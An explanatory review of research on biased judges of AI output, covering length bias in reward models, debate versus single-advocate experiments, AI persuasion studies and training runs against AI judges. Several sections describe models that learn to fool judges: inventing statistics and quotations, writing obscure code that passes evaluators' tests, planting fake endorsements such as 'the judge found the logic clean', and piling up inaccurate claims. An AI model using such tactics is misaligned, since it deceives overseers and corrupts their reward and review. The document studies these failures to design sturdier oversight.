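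### A penalty that moves the bias elsewhere

A correction can remove length bias and still make a chatbot worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to earn high scores from a reward model, with no penalty, a moderate penalty or a strong penalty for each extra token. They ran each version four times.

| Result after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
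|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty did not affect multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have missed the damage.

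This is likely because expressing doubt takes words. A model that has to be brief can drop its qualifications, and reward models tend to score the more confident answer higher. This is especially risky with human raters, who find fewer of the errors in assertive answers. A developer who removes a bias toward long answers could therefore strengthen a bias toward confident ones, which raters are less likely to notice.

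Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias or gone too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. Training leads the chatbot to write different answers, and the correction may behave differently on those. The researchers found that none of 30 published works on reducing bias reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

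They recommend using the corrected reward model to train, or select answers from, at least two different starting models, then measuring the length, confidence and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement with the user) of the results, as well as their accuracy. These checks would reveal a shift toward any of these features, but not toward an unmeasured one. The experiment shows that correcting the scores once isn't enough.

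### Raters who work under the same conditions

All these corrections treat a rater's bias as fixed, although it may change during a working day. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to check whether strain or distress changes what raters prefer. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and approval.

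If a fifth of the ratings come from people under strain, and those people are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer gains 3 points across all ratings. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't reduce the gain, because they share the bias.

Raters who work under shared conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 48 independent raters under the formula for panels of judges with correlated errors. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate chatbots.

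The hypothesis is also untested. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who may see violent or abusive material all day, and it isn't clear how many preference raters work under similar conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for signs of strain in the ratings. A rater's preferences might drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, or many raters' preferences might shift at once when their employer changes a policy. If preferences stay stable after researchers account for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely.

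Testing this requires a record of when each rating was given and by whom, and public datasets often don't identify the rater. A company with both pieces of information could also study length bias by estimating θ separately for each hour of a shift. If θ rose as raters tired, shorter shifts might reduce the bias without any correction to the scores. The company would have to assign comparisons to hours at random, because otherwise the long answers shown later in the day might be better ones.

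## Experiments in which people judge AI advocates

People who rate chatbots mostly compare finished texts, but debate judges and appeals reviewers face an advocate that can answer their objections and return to points they have already doubted. Researchers who study AI debate measure whether judges reach the right answer, while those who study AI persuasion measure how far people change their minds, usually on political questions that have no right answer. Persuasion researchers have also tested longer arguments.

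### The first debates before human judges

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people hard reading-comprehension questions and short debates about the answers. Debates with one turn per side didn't help, and neither did debates with two. Debate did help in a different set-up, where the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. According to Carro and colleagues, Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy in this set-up. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested AI debaters in a similar one in 2024. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan's non-expert human judges were up to 88% accurate.

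These experiments don't show that longer debates work better. A second turn didn't make the 2022 debates work, and the later experiments also changed who could read the text. When debaters can quote from a text the judge can't see, each extra turn may give the judge new information as well as more persistent argument.

### Debate compared with a single advocate

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text in the experiment that included the question about supersonic aircraft. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and pictures of black holes. Each of the 507 people in their analysis judged one case. Some read a debate of at most 600 words. Others questioned a single AI advocate, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one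 in others.

| | Debate (92 people) | Single advocate (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The single advocate changed more judges' minds than the debate did, but the changes made their judgments worse about as often as better. Its judges also gained the most confidence, although they were no more accurate than before.

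The gain from debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The people who read debates happened to start ten points lower than those who met a single advocate. They finished with 53 right answers out of 92, a score that coin tosses would match or beat about 9% of the time. Their changes of answer, 19 for the better and 4 for the worse, are stronger evidence that debate helped than the final score is. People who began with a false belief about the general topic improved from 20% to 44% correct, so most were still wrong after reading the debate. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

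Another group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Reading a debate about one claim might improve a judge's later rulings on related claims, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

In consultancy, the advocate had three turns to argue its case, with no opponent to contradict it. The judge raised doubts between turns. The advocate could make a new point in each turn, so the experiment can't separate the effect of persistence from the effect of new arguments.

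### When the judge is right and the advocate is wrong

Rahman and colleagues recorded how judges who started with the correct answer fared. They recruited 68 people, half of whom shared the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o played every advocate. Each session took about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in which judges could ask questions.

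Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 consultancy sessions, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. That small average change hides large movements in both directions:

| Judge's first answer | Answer the advocate argued for | Consultancy sessions | Judge right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
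| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

The advocate persuaded 75% of mistaken judges when it was right. When it was wrong, it still talked 51% of correct judges out of their answer, in about ten minutes. Judges who shared the scientific consensus kept their correct answer less often against a wrong advocate, in 39.5% of sessions compared with 60.9% for the sceptics. The sceptics may simply have been slower to trust an adviser.

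Judges who shared the consensus moved from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, where the advocate had no opponent, but in only 8.6% of debates, where it had one. Among sceptics, the pattern of changes didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

Debate also gave judges a better idea of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancy, where they heard only one advocate, they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

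Each person judged several claims, so the results are less certain than they would be if the 896 sessions were independent. But both experiments found results in the same direction, using different models and subjects. They support assigning someone to argue against an AI agent's appeal, even when the reviewer seems able to question the agent directly.

### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several judges do better than one. After the experiment, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before reading the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

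The confidence weights therefore improved the final result by only two groups out of 72. Voting itself helped about as much as we would expect from simple averaging. About 59% of the individuals in the relevant experiments were right after the debate, and three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time.

After a debate, judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. In pooled data, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. After consultancy, confidence rose while accuracy stayed flat. Weighting votes by confidence is therefore safer when the judges have heard both sides.

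Discussing a debate after reading it did not make people more accurate. A further 127 people read a debate, gave an answer, and then discussed it online for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Seven people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one and six did the reverse, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The crowd workers in *Cicero* gained far more from discussion, but they had been trained to justify their answers and hadn't already read a debate.

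In another version, 105 people each joined a discussion with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These discussions were gentler than jury deliberations. One of the researchers sat in on the human groups and encouraged everyone to contribute, and no participant was told to keep pushing for a verdict. The finding that discussion made little difference therefore doesn't show how a stubborn member would affect a panel. It does suggest that a panel could vote right after a debate and lose little by skipping discussion.

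### Panels of AI judges

When AI models replaced the human judges, discussion moved them towards the majority's answer. Giving some judges a true starting belief and others a false one kept overall accuracy near 50%. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the rates were 53.8% for the minority and 5.1% for the majority.

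Requiring everyone on a panel to agree also made the panels less accurate, with correct decisions falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief. Their accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%, so a mistaken minority must sometimes have persuaded the others. Panels with a mistaken majority barely improved.

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when they were copies of one model. In the mixed panels, mistaken dissenters yielded more often than correct ones. In three-judge panels of copies, correct dissenters yielded more often, but that difference could be chance after adjusting for confidence. Judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, such as long-held political loyalties or religious beliefs, so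 using different models may not explain all of the benefit.

Debate was also less reliable for AI judges than for people. When the models were not instructed to hold a belief, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from the debates and could be misled by them.

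### The advantage of speaking second

Debaters with the same number of turns don't always have the same chance to reply. If Alice and Bob have three turns each and Alice always goes first, Bob can answer all three of her speeches, but she can't answer his last one.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured the advantage of speaking second. Four AI models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. Each pair of models held 290 debates in which they spoke in turn, for about 200 words at a time. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates.

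The judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the size of the advantage for human judges is unknown. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the extra reply from the effect of having the last word. Either way, the advantage is easy to correct for. In the experiment with 507 people, both debaters wrote each turn without seeing what the other was writing, and the researchers prepared two versions of every debate, with the arguments in opposite orders.

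An appeals process can accidentally create the same imbalance. If an agent may add a note after reading the reason for a block, and nobody answers the note, the agent speaks second. Before ruling, a reviewer could send the note to whoever defends the block for a reply.

### Long conversations with one AI advocate

Persuasion experiments resemble consultancy, since one advocate argues without an opponent, but they are much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had no such conversation.

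Some participants instead read a single 200-word message by the same model. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. The messages moved people by about 7 points, so conversation increased the effect by roughly half. A conversation lets the model respond to objections, but it also contains more text and takes longer, and the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

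*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a wider gap on questions that have right answers. An AI assistant persuaded people 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time with a fixed hint. When people received no feedback, the assistant's past helpfulness did not affect how persuasive it was. A reviewer who never learns whether an agent's earlier claims were correct may likewise keep trusting it.

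Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to persuade people in different ways, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be persuasive. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

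The extra claims were less accurate. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. It still made more true claims than it did without the instruction, but also many more false ones. The researchers estimated that their most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. The average combination produced fewer than six, with 16% inaccurate.

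False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of producing many claims, so a developer who rewards persuasion could make a model less accurate without intending any deception.

Making more claims is different from repeating one, because a new claim can add evidence. A judge whose opinion shifts more after 25 relevant facts than after five may be reasoning well. More claims become a problem when people can't tell which ones are true.

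### An AI advocate held to human length

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing length itself. It compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further.

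The AI advocates' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers therefore ran a version in which the AI was limited to about 55 words per reply and had to wait about as long as a debater before each one. Its advantage over the same debaters, who had received extra coaching in the meantime, disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

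The limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, from roughly 14, even though people talked with it for about as many turns as before. Total text fell from around 1,900 words per conversation to around 350, so removing four fifths of the words left about 70% of the persuasion intact. An organisation that relies on a word limit alone should expect persuasion to fall by a smaller proportion than length.

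Because the experiment changed length and speed together, either could explain the loss of persuasion. Long, fast replies may leave people too little time to think of objections. But the number of claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and claims predicted persuasion better than words did. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, padding adds less than new claims do, and an advocate facing a word limit can regain some persuasiveness by fitting more claims into the same space.

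The evidence that making more claims persuades judges comes mainly from comparing averages across 13 conditions, which also differed in other ways. Coaching is a partial counterexample, because debaters made 54% more claims after it but became only one point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

People were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A judge in this position can't rely on sensing when they have been misled, and needs someone else to check the claims.

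### Whether the effect lasts or builds up

Most of the persuasion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

That helps little when a reviewer rules at the end of the conversation, because the software change will already have gone through by the time the reviewer has any second thoughts. A pause between the argument and the verdict might help, but none of these measurements show how much persuasion wears off in an hour or a day.

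An advocate might try to prevent the fading by returning repeatedly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this always works. The researchers spent eight weeks trying to expose participants to arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, without announcing the purpose. Participants' views hardly changed. In a separate experiment with 1,406 people, a single open conversation with an AI system moved views by 0.36 standard deviations.

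Attention may explain part of the difference, because people in the open conversation knew which issue they were there to discuss. Judges also know which issue is before them, so their situation is more like the open conversation. The field experiment is therefore better evidence about background exposure, such as an agent scattering its case through weeks of logs, than about an advocate who files the same appeal every morning.

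### When one side has more room to argue

The debate experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues gave both sides the same number of turns. That keeps the contest fair, but their results can't show what happens when one side argues longer. In the wordy version of the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, one side's argument was longer, but it also included an added supporting reason, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of that reason.

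The persuasion results suggest why unequal length could be a problem even with an opponent present. The AI with human-length replies made about 12 claims in 350 words. If each debater is allowed 300 words, one can make perhaps ten claims and the other has about 30 words to answer each. If only one side's limit rises to 1,900 words, the opponent has fewer than ten words per claim. Under the rules proposed in 2018, the opponent would need to refute only one claim, but a human judge might instead notice that more than 30 went unanswered.

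An experiment to settle this would let one debater write three times as much as the other, and make the longer side right in half of the debates. In one version the extra words would only repeat earlier points, and in another they would add new claims. If the longer side won 60% of the time, about 200 judges per version would usually be enough to detect the advantage. Detecting a 55% win rate would take nearly 800, several times as many as judged any single version of the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

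## Training runs and tests with AI judges standing in for people

The experiments with human judges used AI debaters that had not been trained on those judges' verdicts. Training a model to win makes arguments that persuade the judge more common, whether or not they are sound.

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's wrong answers that claim the support of experts, and 30% of its other wrong answers. At first only one wrong answer in 100 makes this claim, so the judge accepts 30.3% of all wrong answers, and the weakness would barely show in an audit. Now suppose each round of training makes a type of answer more common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. The odds that a wrong answer claims expert support then double every round. After ten rounds, 91% of wrong answers make the claim, and the judge accepts 57% of all wrong answers, even though the judge hasn't changed.

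Real training is messier, but it can exaggerate a small bias in much the same way, as it did with raters' preference for longer answers. Researchers usually train against a reward model or an AI judge, so it is still unclear whether the tricks a model learns would also work on people.

### People judging a trained model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

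The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

The researchers trained the models against stand-ins for human raters. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

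| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

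The models' answers were barely more correct than before in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. In the first row, people did worse after training than they would have by guessing at random between the two answers.

People tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's work. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the trained models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem.

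The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting itself. In one case it invented statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to follow, so people relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a person tried.

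These models won approval mainly through new but false claims and obscure code. The results don't show how much length or repetition contributed. The models were also small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. But the best reason to take experiments with AI judges seriously is that the models trained only against stand-ins, and what they learned still worked on people.

### An advocate with no opponent

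Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI judge throughout their August 2026 experiment. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the true answers. The judge never changed during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and the share of votes in favour became the reward. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

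With no opponent, the solver's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to add comments in the voice of an already convinced judge, or of an opponent who could find nothing wrong. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

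In one example problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. The solver assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, followed by some selection of the other seven letters, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities, and adding these up over every selection gives the correct answer, 704.

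The solver stated its answer, 128, about ten times. It also invented endorsements, writing that its opponent could find no flaws and that the judge found the logic clean, though neither had yet seen the solution. The judge accepted the answer, but one transcript can't show that the repetition and invented endorsements were the reason. In its assessment, the judge also followed the faulty reasoning step by step, so it might have accepted the solution without them.

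The AI judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language. People who read advertising claims under a bright red label were no better protected, so a general warning looks like a weak defence for both AI and human judges.

### An opponent with a word limit

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who read the solution and tried to persuade the judge that it was wrong. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. These are the highest accuracies that the solver reached on problems it hadn't trained on:

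| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth. The gain is only two points, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one. This matters more than the size of the gain, because a developer who lacks the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point.

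The critic also kept the judge reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 72 of those and 24 of the 25 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 73% of the time, but it scores 0 because it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, 96%.

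These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post about the experiment that the solver's accuracy also collapsed in the preliminary runs where critics without a limit won almost every time. They blame the judge's preference for longer text. They then told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits led to similar peak accuracy.

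Under the word limits, the critic still tried to sway the judge by other means. When limited to 150 words, it used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, though the solver stayed accurate. It also wrote in capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Because a limit makes the critic less clear, it can protect wrong answers as well as right ones. The experiment doesn't show at what length between 150 words and no limit the trouble begins.

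In this version, only the critic had a limit on how much it could write. The critic spoke last, so it could tailor its attack to what the solver had written. A tighter limit for the side that speaks last may be a reasonable way to offset that advantage. An equal limit on both sides might have cut the solution short and left the critic's advantage in place.

The critic was also told to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but it lost the reward each time, and it eventually almost stopped. In separate runs, the researchers rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. It learned this only slowly, although other runs showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade. A correct critic can therefore fail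 to persuade even when it has no incentive to mislead.

The researchers tolerate a misleading critic because they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer, which they want to improve. In an appeals process, however, the verdict takes effect, so a critic that gets a good software change blocked has done damage even if the next proposal is better.

### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

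Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then barely solve the problems on its own, and the critic exploited this by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question.

Allowing the solver a rebuttal made the weakened judge more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single critique. The solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations in its rebuttals, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics once it had two conflicting accounts of it. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal did not help.

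An extra round seems most useful when the judge can't check the answer alone, which will often be true of people who oversee advanced AI. But the round has to let the other side reply. These runs don't test a rule that lets the critic speak twice instead.

### Critics that mislead the judge

Other training runs have gone less well. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and others, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, with a weaker AI as the judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable as training went on.

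Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve. If a solver is right 90% of the time, a critic who objects only to real errors can win at most 10% of debates, and can win more only by misleading the judge. The two experiments also used different models and different limits on reasoning, so problem difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Still, it seems worth checking how often the solver is wrong before rewarding a critic for every rejection.

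In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic could agree with the solver if it thought the answer was right. The researchers did not train the models on the verdicts. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge, three on programming problems and two on visual logic puzzles. They scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones.

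Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge usually checked what the critic told it. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. One of these judges showed signs of independent checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when it heard a single advocate, but in only 16% to 31% when it also heard a critic. With the critic present, it tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were testimony.

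Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, an opponent can't help much if the judge stops examining the answer. A company could test for this by asking reviewers, before they decide, to record one fact they checked themselves.

Giving judges more argument made little difference. In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. On programming problems, adding a second advocate for the same answer didn't close the gap with debate. Rebuttals did help Kenton's weakened judge, but that solver and critic had trained against the judge and learned to bluff, so there was more for rebuttals to correct than with an untrained critic.

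### What makes an AI judge easy to fool

One might expect a judge to be safe as long as it is more capable than the model it judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this in October 2026 with small models and school mathematics problems. Most of the judges were larger than the solvers, and no critic took part. The table shows what happened to a solver with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) under three judges from the same family:

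| Judge's size | Answers the judge accepted, at the start and after 150 steps | Answers that were correct, at the start and after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% and 100% | 33% and 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% and 91% | 33% and 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% and 58% | 33% and 33% |

Even the largest of these judges accepted more answers without the solver becoming more accurate. The judge doesn't fully explain this, because the same small solver also made no clear gain when its reward was based on the true answers. A solver three times as large improved by about five points with true answers, but showed no detectable improvement with any of the judges.

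Across 12 combinations of solver and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong answers by the end (a correlation of −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14). It is less clear what determines how quickly a solver learns to fool a judge. In both comparisons that Wang specified in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the solver was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a larger lead protected the judge. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of the lead's size from that of the judge's quality.

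An AI judge's size alone is a poor guide to its quality. Judges from different model families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, differed widely in how many wrong answers they came to accept. Testing judges on the task is therefore a better way for a developer to choose one than picking the largest available.

The answers that fooled these judges weren't always wordy or emphatic. In one answer, about three people who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, the solver worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. In the one combination where Wang compared lengths, wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the others 183. But the solver could write at most 256 tokens, which left little room for it to learn to fool the judge with longer answers, and a strict limit like this can prevent padding without stopping the judge from accepting fluent mistakes.

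### Stronger advocates in legal disputes

Unlike mathematics problems, many court appeals are matters of judgment. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 court cases that had divided real appeal judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of varying quality wrote arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers then gave AI judges the facts and one argument for each side, choosing at random which model argued which side.

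Because of this random assignment, an AI judge that ignored the quality of advocacy would side with the stronger advocate about half the time. In an article for the Law Society of Ireland, Suttle reports that the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The experiment had 24,000 trials with 20 models or model set-ups, all of which were measurably persuadable. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63% to more than 90% of the time.

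A judge should respond to a better argument, so these figures don't show how much of the influence was improper. The win rates alone also don't show whether the stronger advocates succeeded through better legal points, better wording or more arguments. Suttle notes that nobody knows whether human judges would be harder to persuade in the same cases.

The results raise a problem for any process that relies on opposing sides. Debaters in most AI experiments are evenly matched because they are copies of one model. But when an AI agent appeals against a block, its opponent may be an older filter that gives a one-line reason. Giving both sides the same number of words would not fix that imbalance. A company could instead have a model as capable as the agent argue for the block.

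### How closely AI judges resemble people

AI judges and people both prefer longer texts, but the experiments don't show which are more biased. Human evaluators favoured reviews that researchers had padded only once, by hand, whereas Kenton's critic learned what worked over a whole training run. A fair comparison would give people and AI judges the same texts, including some written by models trained against each kind of judge.

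Repetition can sway AI models even when length stays the same. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested models on a 362-token text, mostly empty padding, and varied how many times the text repeated the conclusion. A few repeats made the text much more persuasive, but adding more or changing where they appeared made little difference. People's belief in trivia statements also rises most over the first few encounters.

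But a single AI judge may not behave like the average person. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that some models rated repeated statements as truer, while GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly and it rated repeated statements as less interesting. Researchers who used only that model to study repetition might wrongly conclude that repetition doesn't sway people.

Human and AI judges also both tend to yield to a majority. Most jurors who privately disagreed with their jury went along with it, and AI judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as those in the majority. The reasons may differ, since jurors described distress and social pressure, while a model may simply treat the other votes as evidence. Secret ballots and other remedies that reduce embarrassment could therefore work for people but do little for models.

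Human judges aren't perfectly consistent either. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges keep the same preference when two answers swap places. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, and human annotators in about a third of comparisons on complex tasks. Having a model write its own criteria before judging reduced its inconsistency by about 16%. A consistent judge may still be easy to sway, since one who always prefers the longer answer would pass this test.

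*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge the same persuasive replies three times, and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict all three times for 89.8% of them. This consistency makes it easy for a model in training to learn an AI judge's weaknesses. The weaknesses of a changing group of human raters are harder to learn, unless most of the raters share them. Some tricks may also fail on people, such as writing "the judge is convinced" in a submission, which is more likely to annoy a person than persuade them.

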